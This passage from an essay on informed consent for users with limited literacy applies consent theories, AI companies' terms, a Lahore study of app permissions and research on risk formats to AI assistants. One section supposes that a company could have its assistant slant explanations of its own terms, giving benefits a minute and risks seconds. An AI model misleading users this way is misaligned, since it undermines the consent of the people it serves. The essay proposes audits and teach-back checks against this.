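Millum and Bromwich also treat consent as permission, but they require much less understanding. The person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, which means that both sides share an understanding of which rights she is giving up. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" permits a thin needle in the arm and a small amount of blood. A nurse who takes a pint can't defend herself by pointing to the literal meaning of the words.

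In the harder example from their 2018 paper, a squeamish patient agrees to "a needle" for a muscle biopsy, imagining the thin kind used for blood tests when the doctor means a much thicker one. He has consented if he understood "needle" to mean any medical needle. But if he understood only the thin kind and she meant only the thick kind, they failed to communicate and he has consented to nothing. The same could happen with "pay your bills". Noreen may take it to mean gas and electricity, while the company means any demand for money that arrives in the post, including a debt collector's demand that she is disputing.

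Millum and Bromwich have a separate explanation of why people must be told about risks. In their main example, a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B and may have unknown risks, and he understands her perfectly. In one version, nobody knows about a further risk, C. In the other, the researcher knows about C but doesn't mention it. The volunteer understands the same facts in both versions, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. So the withholding invalidates his consent, because it gives her illegitimate control over his decision. To avoid this, she must tell him any information she has that she has reason to think is relevant to his decision and judges he would reasonably expect to hear. If she does, his consent can still be valid even if he fails to understand what she tells him.

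For people with limited literacy, the important condition is about how the researcher explains the risks. If she explains them in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls his decision as much as if she had said nothing, and jargon can have the same effect. Millum and Bromwich extend this to researchers who keep using methods they know don't work when better ones are available. A company that knows a quarter of adults have trouble with written text, sells a product that talks, and still explains its risks only in writing seems to be in the same position.

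Millum and Bromwich's account can look too permissive, but they also think that researchers have a duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. In their 2021 paper, they imagine Billy, who has epilepsy and agrees to let surgeons implant an experimental device in his brain. He stares out of the window while the doctor talks him through it. He knows that the surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may well be valid. Millum and Bromwich still think it would be wrong to enrol him without making sure he understands the risks.

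### Ignorance that nobody caused

The example of risk C shows that withholding information can invalidate consent, but it doesn't show that ignorance of a risk never does so by itself. Tom Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) tests this with a case in which nobody withholds anything. A refugee is trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic could pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic could instead wait for engineers, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee, or prop up the roof with a beam that would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language. The medic manages to gesture that he could move the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

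Suppose a medic has done all he can to explain, and a refugee gives a thumbs-up, knowing that he is agreeing to be moved. Dougherty still thinks the thumbs-up doesn't justify moving the refugee. The medic has to do what is best for him, as he would if the refugee were unconscious. So valid consent requires a person to understand the major risks and benefits, roughly how large they are, and the alternatives, whatever the other side did or could have done. She needn't understand minor side effects or the purpose of a study, though she should usually be told about them.

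Millum and Bromwich could answer that the refugee did consent, and that the medic still has a duty of care. Either way, the medic should pick the option that is best for the refugee. The disagreement matters more after something has gone wrong. If Noreen's consent never covered the risk of double payments, she has a stronger claim to her money back than if she consented validly and the company merely gave her poor advice.

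Dougherty also distinguishes ignorance that a person chose from ignorance she couldn't help. Someone who ticks a box without reading terms of reasonable length takes responsibility for not knowing what is in them, so her ignorance doesn't invalidate her consent. Someone who tries to understand and fails can sometimes also accept the risk, if she knows roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. Neither principle covers ignorance of every fact. He therefore thinks the comprehension studies justify "neither blanket pessimism nor blanket optimism", because whether consent is valid depends on which facts people missed.

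### Four people who agree

These theories were mostly built for medicine. The following four invented people are agreeing to an assistant.

Noreen hears a spoken summary. The assistant tells her that it can pay her gas, electricity and phone bills from her bank account, that she may say no, and that she can stop it at any time. It doesn't mention that it sometimes pays a bill twice or that company staff may look at her letters. She says yes. By Millum and Bromwich's test, she understands the payments well enough, and she has permitted them unless the missing risk would have changed her mind. She hasn't permitted staff to read her letters, because that was never part of what the two sides understood. Faden and Beauchamp would ask whether she knew the material risks from elsewhere. She may know what happens when a payment hits an empty account, but she has no way of knowing about the double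 payments. Dougherty would find her consent doubtful for the same reason, and Sreenivasan could hardly say that the company had taken reasonable steps to explain. None of them has a reason to object to the summary being spoken, and two more sentences, on the double payments and the staff access, would probably have satisfied them all.

Desmond reads poorly and asks his nephew to sort out his phone. The nephew installs the assistant, turns on payments and taps "agree". Delegating can be autonomous, and Faden and Beauchamp say that a patient may authorise a doctor to make all his medical decisions. But Desmond would have to understand that he was handing over decisions of this kind and intend to do so. If he only put up with his nephew's enthusiasm, he assented without authorising anything. Dougherty discusses the scope of consent using the example of someone who agrees to a surprise. She plausibly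 agrees to the range of things she has in mind, and she can fairly complain if the surprise turns out to be a punch. Desmond probably had larger type and a voice in mind, so his request doesn't cover a program that spends his money. A short spoken question to him before the first payment would settle whether he agrees to that.

Helen is a retired solicitor who accepts the terms without reading them. Faden and Beauchamp would say that she has satisfied the company's rules, but has authorised the arrangement only so far as she understands it from other sources. Millum and Bromwich would count her consent as valid if she knows what the assistant will do and the company hasn't hidden anything. Dougherty would hold her responsible for not knowing the ordinary terms, but only if they are of reasonable length. Even then, it isn't clear that he would hold her responsible for not knowing about a major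 risk. If Noreen taps the same button, Dougherty's principle about chosen ignorance doesn't apply to her, because she couldn't have read the terms. The company receives the same tap from both women and can't tell whose ignorance was chosen, which is a good reason to put anything important where Noreen will take it in.

Amir has low numeracy. He understands that the assistant pays his bills and sometimes gets one wrong, but an error rate of "3%" means nothing to him. Millum and Bromwich would accept his consent, although a percentage is not a proper disclosure to someone the company knows can't use it. Dougherty would want him to have a rough idea of the odds. With three bills a month, Amir can expect about one mistake a year, so if he believes it will never happen to him, he has misjudged the size of the risk and his consent looks weak. For Faden and Beauchamp, it depends on whether the odds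 are material. They might not be for a phone bill with easy refunds, but they would be for advice about a heart medicine. If the company itself doesn't know the odds, perhaps because it has just replaced the underlying model, Amir can still validly consent as long as the company tells him it doesn't know, like the volunteer who agreed before anyone knew of risk C.

### The least a user must grasp

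The table applies each theory to four facts about an assistant that acts for the user. "Grasp" means her consent is invalid if she doesn't understand the fact. "Hear" means the company must tell her in a way she could follow, but her consent is valid even if she doesn't understand it. None of these philosophers wrote about AI assistants, so the entries are inferences from their general arguments.

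| | She may refuse | What it will do in her name | Who sees her data | What could go badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Grasp | Grasp, and that she shares responsibility | Grasp, if it bears on a reasonable person's decision | Grasp |
| Sreenivasan | Grasp | Grasp, in basic terms | Hear | Hear, if an independent body has found the arrangement good for her |
| Manson and O'Neill | Grasp | Grasp | Grasp | Grasp |
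| Millum and Bromwich | Grasp, and how to do it | Grasp | Grasp, where it needs her permission | Hear, with a duty to check when the stakes are high |
| Dougherty | Grasp | Probably grasp | Hear, unless the exposure is a major risk | Grasp, roughly, along with the alternatives |

The entries for Manson and O'Neill follow Dougherty's reading, on which consent requires successful communication. The data column covers privacy. If company staff are going to read Noreen's private letters, their access is part of what she is consenting to, because people normally need permission to read such letters. She therefore has to understand that access, just as she has to understand the payments. If the loss of privacy were just a risk, Millum and Bromwich would require only that she hear about it.

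All five theories include the right to refuse and a basic description of what the assistant will do. They disagree mainly about serious risks, and less so as the stakes rise, because Millum and Bromwich would then want the company to check her understanding anyway. For an assistant that moves money or advises on medicines, it seems safest to require that she understand all four facts.

The information a person needs to give valid consent is brief enough to convey without written text, and there is some evidence that people can understand far more. Katie Mantell's report for SciDev.Net describes a study in Haiti in which 80% of participants passed a test on a complex consent form after a Haitian social worker explained it in depth, using visual props for the key messages. The social worker could notice confusion, though, so an assistant reading out a script would probably do worse.

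The easiest fact to convey by voice is that the user can refuse. The assistant can ask for consent, accept a no, and go on reading her letters as before, so she learns from experience that refusing carries no penalty. The trial studies also suggest that people remember this fact well. If the company withdraws other help when she refuses, she is penalized however the request is worded.

The assistant can show her what it will do in her name by rehearsing it. It might take last month's gas bill and tell her the amount it would have paid, the date and the account, then ask her what will happen when the next bill comes. A rehearsal also reveals differences like the one over the biopsy needle, because she can object when the assistant offers to pay the debt collector.

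A user with limited literacy will find it harder to understand who sees her data, because she will never watch it happen. A plain spoken sentence can explain that the company's employees may read her letters. Speech is much less suited to explaining how long the company keeps copies or which other firms may receive them. For these details, it is useful to follow Millum and Bromwich, who advise telling people what they would reasonably expect to hear, then asking whether they want to know more.

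For serious risks, a short story would probably work better than a definition. Noreen handles cash and knows about weeks when money is short, so she can picture the assistant paying the gas company twice and leaving too little for the rent. From that she learns the kind of harm and its size. How often it happens is harder to convey by voice, particularly to someone who gets confused by percentages. She also needs to hear the alternatives, which are easy to leave out of a spoken summary. She could keep paying at the post office, or she could have the assistant read the bills aloud and then pay them herself.

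## App terms, permission requests and AI that explains them

People usually agree to an AI assistant by accepting written terms, granting phone permissions and connecting their accounts, rather than through a conversation like that. Under some contracts, they agree just by using the product.

### How a user agrees

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ChatGPT in most of the world, a person accepts the contract by using the service. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, the contract forms when a person confirms that they accept it or otherwise uses the service. So Noreen enters a contract with OpenAI if she asks ChatGPT one question about her gas bill. That contract brings in other documents, including OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, which prevail wherever they conflict with the main agreement. Someone who read the main terms carefully could therefore still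 be wrong about what they had accepted. OpenAI explains what it does with users' data in a separate privacy policy.

A user with an assistant on her phone also has permissions to manage. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* listed call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content among the data Gemini may collect from a phone. Gemini runs inside the Google app, so a user has to change these permissions there, even if she installed Gemini separately. She can also connect Gemini to her email, photos and messaging apps, and any outside company then handles the data it receives under its own policy. She also chooses how often Gemini must ask before it acts, with options from "Don't allow" through "Allow once" to "Always allow".

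If Noreen turned off a setting called Keep activity to keep her future chats out of training, Gemini could no longer look things up in her Gmail or carry out tasks for her in a web browser. If she turned it back on, Gemini would regain access to all the apps she had connected before.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also let the user opt out of training, but the company still trains on a conversation if its safety review flags it or if the user rates an answer, for instance by tapping the thumbs-up. People who struggle with text often navigate a phone by its icons, and they could easily tap the thumb without knowing what it permits.

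The table lists what the three companies ask the user to accept. The entries for ChatGPT come from the terms that apply outside Europe.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers | She must evaluate them for accuracy before using them | She should confirm them independently | She should not rely on them for medical, legal or financial help |
| Mistakes | She uses the output at her sole risk | She is responsible for every action Claude takes for her | She is responsible for what Gemini does in her apps |
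| Training on her chats | Yes, unless she opts out | Yes, unless she opts out, with the exceptions above | Yes, while Keep activity is on |

Noreen wants an assistant mainly for her letters and medicines, but these companies tell her not to rely on one for similar uses. OpenAI and Anthropic also cap what they will pay her at $100 or her recent subscription fees, whichever is greater. Both exclude indirect losses, which would probably include the bank charge when a double payment leaves too little for the rent. Both companies acknowledge that local law overrides some of these limits, but a user would need to know the law to benefit.

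Other companies' terms are much the same. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of six assistants as of November 2025. All six companies made the user responsible for the output, gave no assurance of accuracy and reserved the right to change the service without notice. None clearly described what the service does. Pandit and colleagues argue that users can't take responsibility for the output, because the company alone controls the model and gives them no guidance.

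### How hard the documents are to read

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, a level that corresponds to the last years of a university degree. The 21-page form from the stroke-prevention trial was at grade 10.7. The AI policies averaged 3,346 words, so an assistant would need about 22 minutes to read one aloud at 150 words a minute. Roughly three-quarters of the sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", and the readability formula does not measure vagueness.

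The same formula gives very different scores for single sentences from the terms. OpenAI's instruction to evaluate output before using it has 26 words and scores 17.7. Anthropic's version, "You should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy", scores 13.5. Google's page on letting Gemini operate other apps includes the sentence "You're responsible for what it does on your behalf, so supervise it closely", which scores 7.6. Three sentences are too few to rank the companies. Many people with limited literacy could read Google's sentence, but they still wouldn't know how to supervise a program.

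Trained readers also find the terms hard. Pandit's team had two people answer 59 questions from each company's documents. In 86 cases, about a quarter of the total, the two gave different answers or one of them missed something. Only Mistral kept all its terms in one document. The two readers differed twice on Mistral's terms and 24 times on those for Microsoft's Copilot. One company is weak evidence, but splitting the terms across documents is probably part of the problem, and it is common. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI relied on at least six separate policies.

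Most users don't act on any of this. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which 7% had opted out of training. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes ten computer science students who gave little thought to privacy while using a simulated ChatGPT. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as names or addresses, and they started to remove the details or change the settings. Practice may explain some of the change, since all the students saw the panel in their second session. Still, a notice that interrupts at the moment of sending seems more useful than a policy accepted months before. This panel used text and drop-down menus, so Noreen would need a spoken one.

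### When the agreement changes

A user's agreement also covers later versions of the terms, which she hasn't seen. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that materially harm the user. All other changes take effect as soon as the company posts them. Under Anthropic's terms, someone who keeps using the service after an update has agreed to it. Stanford (2025) reported one such update, in which Anthropic began to train on customers' chats by default. These documents can change often. By 13 October 2026, Google had replaced the Gemini notice dated 10 August, and on 26 October it revised the questions and answers beneath the notice.

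The sale of Character.AI is a good test of how far this sort of agreement extends. Character.AI runs a companion service where people hold long conversations with AI characters. These conversations feel private, but Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that nothing like a doctor's duty of secrecy protects them. Futurism (2026) reported the company's collapse in October 2026 in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, and TechSpot (2026) covered the objections that followed in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which still needs a court's approval. Character.AI announced that users' data would move to the buyer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under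 18.

Users may have agreed to this sale legally without meaningfully consenting to it. Companies commonly reserve the right to pass a contract to a successor, as OpenAI does in one sentence near the end of its terms, and a court may well enforce such a clause. But even a user who knew about the clause wouldn't know who the successor might be. On Millum and Bromwich's account, consent depends on what both sides understood when the user said yes. Someone who tells a chatbot about her marriage probably realises that the company stores the conversation, but she is much less likely to have thought about whoever bids for the company after a bankruptcy. Dougherty also holds that consent to something unspecified covers only the range of things the person had in mind, which for most people wouldn't include this sale.

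There is also a case for transferring the data. People know vaguely that companies change hands, and moving the data lets them go on talking to the same characters. Deleting it would also have happened without their consent, and some would have minded that more. The obvious solution is to ask again. A voice could say that a new company will own the app and keep the old chats, then ask whether the user wants that or would rather have them deleted. Even a person who can't read the terms could answer. It is harder to decide what to do about the many users who never reply. If the company deletes their chats, the platform sells for less and the creditors lose money, and if it transfers them, it is again treating silence as consent.

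### Factory workers in Lahore

The most direct evidence on permissions and limited literacy comes from interviews with 34 workers at a factory in Lahore, Pakistan, reported in *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (Pervez, Rahat and colleagues, 2026). The 24 men and 10 women all said they had difficulty with text-heavy phone screens. The median schooling was eight years for the men and none for the women. The interviews were in Urdu and took about 14 minutes each.

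Twenty-eight of the workers did not recall an app ever asking them for permission. When the researchers showed them a printed screenshot of an ordinary permission request, seven still said they had never seen one. Nineteen didn't know why apps ask. One worker thought the requests protected users from fraud, while another saw them as a step towards blackmail. Three underestimated what an app can do, including one who was sure that his photos could reach other people only if he sent them.

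Someone can understand a permission request and later forget it. According to the paper's abstract, 85% of participants did not understand basic permissions, but this figure seems to count everyone except the five who remembered a request. People forget routine taps, and university graduates might also do badly if asked about them. Pervez and colleagues accept that poor recall probably explains many of the answers.

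The researchers also asked the workers to read the real privacy policy of a finance app. Two people could read it and explain it. Six understood it somewhat, seven could read the words but not understand them, and the other nineteen could read small words at most. The policy was in English, though, and some of the workers could read Urdu, so the result reflects both limited literacy and the difficulty of a foreign language. A good translation would have helped only some of them.

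The paper reports the workers' schooling inconsistently. The table of participants lists 15 people with up to five grades of school, 7 with six to eight, and 12 with nine or more. The table of reading results lists 17, 15 and 2 people in the same groups. In the reading results, the two people who could explain the policy are the only two with nine or more grades, so education seems to predict understanding perfectly. If the participant table is right, at least ten people with that much schooling couldn't explain the policy, and several more years of school would not have solved the problem.

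Eight workers relied on a relative or a shopkeeper to install apps for them. Permission requests typically appear during set-up, so the helper answers them and the phone's owner never sees them. One worker said, "The girl who downloaded things for me told me my data is protected." The girl may have believed this, or she may have just wanted to finish the job.

AI companies' terms barely allow for such helpers. OpenAI requires anyone who creates an account for another person to have the authority to accept the terms for them, which a shopkeeper ordinarily doesn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid users from making their accounts available to anyone else, so a daughter who keeps her father's password to fix things for him is probably breaking the rules. Better wording in a permission request doesn't help the father, because he never hears it. A spoken question when he first uses the assistant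 might help him, as it might help Desmond, as long as the assistant can tell whether he or his daughter is answering.

The workers had reason to be wary of apps. Pervez and colleagues examined 50, mostly for loans and other financial services, and found that 40 requested at least two sensitive permissions unrelated to their purpose. Small-loan apps often requested access to call logs and text messages. Earlier research had found that lenders used borrowers' contacts to shame them into repaying, and one of the Lahore workers had heard that the apps "call your cousins and annoy you".

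### What the summaries and pictures changed

Pervez and colleagues then used AI to explain the apps to the same 34 people. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarized each app's privacy policy in at most 250 words, covering what data the app collects, why, and the risks. The researchers had the summaries translated into simple Urdu and converted to speech. They also produced pictures of the worst that could happen. The picture for the location permission, for example, showed a stranger tracking a family's home, and the text with the camera picture described blackmail with private videos. They made the pictures and text alarming because people ignore ordinary warnings.

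Each participant saw an app's page in the Play Store and rated how confident they would be about installing it. They rated their confidence again after hearing the summary and once more after seeing the pictures.

| | Before | After the audio summary | After the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% confident | 86% cautious | 94% cautious |
| Women | 73% confident | 42% cautious, 45% neutral | 92% cautious |

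These shifts are large, but the figures behind them are doubtful. The men's ratings before the summary add up to 109% once the 21% listed as distrustful are included. With ten women, every percentage should be a multiple of ten, so 42% is impossible unless each woman rated several apps, which the paper doesn't mention. The overall direction is probably right, since only very large errors would reverse it, but the exact numbers are not usable.

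The experiment had no control group. The researchers had already interviewed the participants about the dangers of apps and explained what permissions do. When the same researchers came back with a recording about risks and asked for a new rating, the workers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, especially as this happened at their workplace. All participants also heard the summary before seeing the pictures, so the second shift could come from hearing about the risks twice.

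Pervez and colleagues conclude that explanations like these can markedly improve comprehension, but they did not test comprehension afterwards. They could have asked each worker to explain what the app collects, as they had with the privacy policy, and compared the answers. A rating of "cautious" shows that the message sounded like bad news, but not that the listener knows which permission to refuse or knows that refusing is possible.

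The researchers also did not check whether people became more cautious about bad apps than about good ones. Their 50 apps included the money-transfer service Wise, a bank and an app for government payments. A worker who rejects all of these has become more cautious without getting better at judging apps, and may end up borrowing from a worse lender. Pervez and colleagues acknowledge that alarming pictures could frighten people away from legitimate financial services.

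The study does show, more modestly, that people who could read little or none of a written policy reacted to its content when they heard a spoken version in their own language, which they had never done with the written version. The equivalent test for an assistant would be to have it explain two versions of the same feature, one with a serious hidden drawback and one without, and see whether listeners can tell them apart.

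### Can software explain a consent form?

Long before language models, Bickmore, Pfeifer and Paasche-Orlow (2009), in *Using computer agents to explain medical documents to patients with low health literacy*, built an animated character that talked people through a consent form for a genetic research collection. They randomly assigned participants to the character, a human explainer or studying the form alone. Whatever their health literacy, participants were most satisfied with the character and most willing to sign after talking to it. Those with adequate health literacy also understood the form best with the character, but those with limited health literacy understood little in any of the three groups.

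The study was small and its technology is now very old, but its result for the weaker group is worrying. The character made them more willing to sign without improving their understanding, so a company that judged such a tool by satisfaction and sign-up rates would think it a success.

Language models have made it easy to rewrite consent forms. In *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, Ali, Connolly and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simplify forms from 15 academic medical centres. The average reading level fell from first-year college to eighth grade, and doctors and a malpractice lawyer judged that the simplified forms kept their medical and legal content. Results for privacy policies were more mixed. In *Assessing ChatGPT's Efficacy in Interpreting Privacy Policies*, ChatGPT-4 made 56 of 102 policies easier to read and some of the others harder. Newer models would very probably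 do better on this test. But neither study tested whether readers understood the text, and a text can be easier to read because it leaves things out, as the three-page form in the stroke-prevention experiment did.

The Lahore summaries run the same risk. At 250 words, a summary is less than a tenth of the length of an average AI company's privacy policy. The model was required to cover the data, the purpose and the risks, but not the user's right to refuse or her alternatives, which are two of the things she most needs to hear.

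Two lawyers checked ten of Pervez and colleagues' summaries for errors. They found no invented data practices, though two summaries needed small edits to clarify the clauses on data sharing. Ten is too few to give much reassurance. If a quarter of all the summaries had contained an invented practice, a sample of ten would still have had about a 6% chance of containing none. Pervez and colleagues mention no similar check of the Urdu translations that the workers heard.

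Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, describe a way to organise such checks. In their system, a language model writes medication instructions for people with cognitive disabilities or poor sight. Software then compares each text with the prescription data and measures how readable it is. If the dose doesn't match, a warning is missing or the text is too hard to read, the system holds the text back until a person has reviewed it. They haven't yet tested the system with users. This approach would suit app terms rather well, because a company has one set of terms for millions of customers, so a person could check every explanation it records in advance. Live conversations would be harder to check, since the assistant composes each answer on the spot.

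A live conversation might also help users most. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2024) considers letting a language model obtain consent before surgery. It points out that hospitals already give this task to junior staff who may lack the time or knowledge to do it well, and concludes that a model could be considerably better in some situations. The comparison is fair for a hospital, where a surgeon can still step in. Someone installing an app at home has nobody to explain the terms, so even a mediocre AI explainer might be an improvement, but she also has nobody to notice when it goes wrong.

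### An assistant that explains its own terms

Tao and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have added AI features that help people search and understand their policies. With these features, a company's own product explains the company's contract, and the company benefits when the user accepts.

The company can slant its assistant's explanations without making it lie. It trains the model and writes its hidden instructions, so it can decide which facts come first and how worrying they sound. An explanation of the bill-paying feature might spend a minute on how it avoids late fees and four seconds on the risk of double payments, and every sentence could be true. Even researchers without the company's interests can introduce a slant. Pervez and colleagues, who wanted to protect people from predatory lenders, instructed their model to write as though a representative of the app were speaking.

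The explanation also doesn't bind the company. Suppose the assistant tells Noreen that she will get her money back if it pays a bill twice. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, the written terms are the entire agreement, and users should not treat the assistant's output as a sole source of truth. On paper, Noreen has therefore agreed to the written text and not to what she heard, although consumer law in some countries might protect her. She can't read the text to check whether it matches the explanation.

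It is reasonable to let a company's assistant explain the company's terms, even though the company wants users to accept them. Human explainers have interests too. A surgeon who explains an operation usually hopes to perform it, and we still let him explain it. A company that taught its assistant to mislead customers would also risk being caught, because it would be misleading a huge number of people and leaving records, and former employees talk. For many users, the realistic alternative is no explanation at all. But these reasons don't justify treating the assistant's explanation as proof that the user understood.

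One remedy is a tool from a third party, such as a consumer charity or regulator, that reads the terms and answers questions about them. Researchers have built prototypes, including the one in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025). The tool's maker would have no stake in the answers. But users would have to know the tool exists, install it and trust it, and the Lahore workers who needed a shopkeeper to install an app would need his help again. The tool would also have its own terms. A charity could avoid most of these problems by writing and recording one explanation for each major assistant, and the company would have to play it before the user agrees.

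The other remedy is for the assistant to run a teach-back. If the company designs all of it, the assistant may accept a vague answer such as "yes, it pays my bills." An outside body should therefore write the questions and decide which answers are correct. For bill payments, one question might be what happens if the gas bill is paid twice, and "I lose the money until I complain" would be a better answer than repeating the terms.

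Outsiders can also test the explanations directly by posing as customers, so that nobody has to listen to Noreen's real conversations. If the assistant left out the risk of double payments in 1% of its explanations, an auditor who requested 300 would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission. The auditor would have to look like an ordinary user, since the company could otherwise give auditors a better explanation, and repeat the test whenever the company changed the model or the terms.

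As with teach-to-goal in clinical trials, some people will still not pass the quiz after several attempts. The assistant should then leave the bill-paying feature off and keep reading their letters, so that they lose only the feature they did not understand. Nobody seems to have tested an automated teach-back of this kind with people who have limited literacy. Bickmore's experiment suggests that such a test should measure whether the people who understood least were also less likely to agree.

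## Risk numbers and AI accuracy figures

Explaining what an assistant does eventually includes explaining how often it goes wrong. Amir gets stuck here, because "3%" means nothing to him. AI companies usually express this as a number, such as a test score or a percentage next to an answer. Doctors have given patients similar numbers for decades, and researchers have tested how patients interpret them.

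### Why risk figures are hard to use

People who quote a percentage often don't say what it is a percentage of. If Amir hears that the assistant "makes mistakes 3% of the time", he could take this to mean mistakes on 3 of every 100 bills, mistakes for 3 of every 100 customers, or an amount that is 3% off on every bill. The first would mean about one wrong bill a year for him, the second probably none, and the third a small error on every bill.

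Changes in risk are even harder to understand. In the survey reported in *Impact of numeracy on understanding of prostate cancer risk reduction*, men estimated how many of 1,000 average men would die of prostate cancer with and without a screening test. The correct answers were 4 with screening and 5 without, and the men answered more accurately when they were told the risk without screening. A clinic could truthfully describe this difference as a 20% reduction in deaths (the relative change) or as one fewer death per 1,000 men (the absolute change). Likewise, an AI company that announces "half as many errors" may have reduced its error rate from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

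Relative figures also persuade people more. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) report in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that relative figures have a larger effect than absolute ones on how effective people think something is, but that people do basic sums more accurately with absolute figures. In an earlier review for the medical research network Cochrane, Akl and colleagues (2011) found that people judge the same reduction to be larger when it is given in relative rather than absolute terms.

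Fractions with different denominators are also confusing, since 1 in 25 is a smaller risk than 1 in 20 although 25 is the larger number. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) report strong evidence that a chance also seems bigger when it is written as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a count out of 100. So "1 in 20 answers is wrong" would probably worry users more than "5 in 100 answers are wrong".

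Words such as "rare" avoid arithmetic, but people disagree about what they mean. European medicine leaflets use "common" for side effects that affect between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, which is less often than most people would guess. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of written health information and found that describing risks in words led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

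### How many people can use them

Researchers sent 500 randomly selected female veterans from a New England registry one of four questionnaires, which presented the same information about mammography in different ways. Of those eligible, 61% replied. The women estimated their own risk of dying of breast cancer with and without mammography, and the researchers checked whether the two estimates differed by as much as the information implied. They also asked three simple numeracy questions. Of the women who got none right, 5.8% adjusted their estimates correctly, compared with 8.9% of those who got one right, 23.7% of those who got two and 40% of those who got all three.

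Although 96% of the women had finished high school, a third thought that a fair coin would land heads fewer than 300 times in 1,000 flips. Some women who were counted as wrong may have understood the risk figures but doubted that they applied to them. But such doubt doesn't easily explain why accuracy rose so steeply with numeracy, whichever way the researchers presented the information.

In *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples*, only 18% of 463 well-educated Americans aged 40 and over answered all three general questions correctly. Between 16% and 20% got the easiest questions wrong, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk. In *Health numeracy in Japan*, respondents answered nearly 90% of the items on a Japanese version of the scale correctly, far more than the Americans. That fits the OECD's finding that Japan has the smallest share of low-skilled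 adults. Still, almost 30% of the Japanese respondents made errors when converting a percentage with a decimal point into a number of people.

### A symptom checker that is 90% accurate

The most misleading figures are conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing when another is already true. Suppose 1,000 people use a symptom checker and 10 of them are seriously ill. The checker flags 9 of those 10, and also 99 of the other 990.

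| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 90% of the ill people, clears 90% of the others and gives the right result to 900 of the 1,000. Its maker could truthfully call it 90% accurate. A user who knows this and then gets a flag will probably think she is 90% likely to be ill, but only 9 of the 108 flagged people are, or about 8%. The mistake is to confuse the chance of a flag if she is ill with the chance that she is ill if she gets a flag. Bayes' rule connects the two:

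P(ill, given a flag) = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 0.083

The flag is still useful because it raises her estimated chance of serious illness from 1% to 8%, which is a good reason to ring a doctor, though not to panic. The accuracy figure doesn't show how useful the checker is, because a program that told everybody they were fine would be 99% accurate on the same people and miss everyone who was seriously ill.

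The answer also depends on who uses the checker. If 300 of 1,000 people in an emergency department are seriously ill, the same checker flags 270 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700, so a flag means a 79% chance of serious illness.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls the counts in the table natural frequencies because they follow one group of people step by step. A reader can divide 9 by 108 without learning Bayes' rule. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) pooled twenty years of experiments and report that both the public and medical professionals do poorly on such problems when given conditional probabilities and better when given natural frequencies.

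Natural frequencies help, but most people still cannot solve these problems with them. The collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019) includes a paper whose title gives the share who can as only 24%. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, in which 36.2% correctly worked out what a positive test meant from natural frequencies, against 21.6% from odds and likelihood ratios. If most medical and psychology students fail, people with low numeracy will mostly fail too. The checker's maker should do the calculation for them and say, with the flag, that about 8 of every 100 people who get this message turn out to be seriously ill.

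### Formats for people with low numeracy

The Making Numbers Meaningful project, introduced in an article by Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, is the largest review of formats for giving health probabilities to the public. It covers 316 articles, and its main conclusion is that no format is best for every purpose. It rates much of the evidence as weak or insufficient, mostly because few studies were comparable.

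Some of its advice is well supported. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that people calculate the difference between two risks more easily from "25 in 100 and 5 in 100" than from percentages or from "1 in 4 and 1 in 20". They advise against making readers calculate at all. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) report that people do better when the denominators match, and that in one large study each extra digit after the decimal point made a percentage harder to remember.

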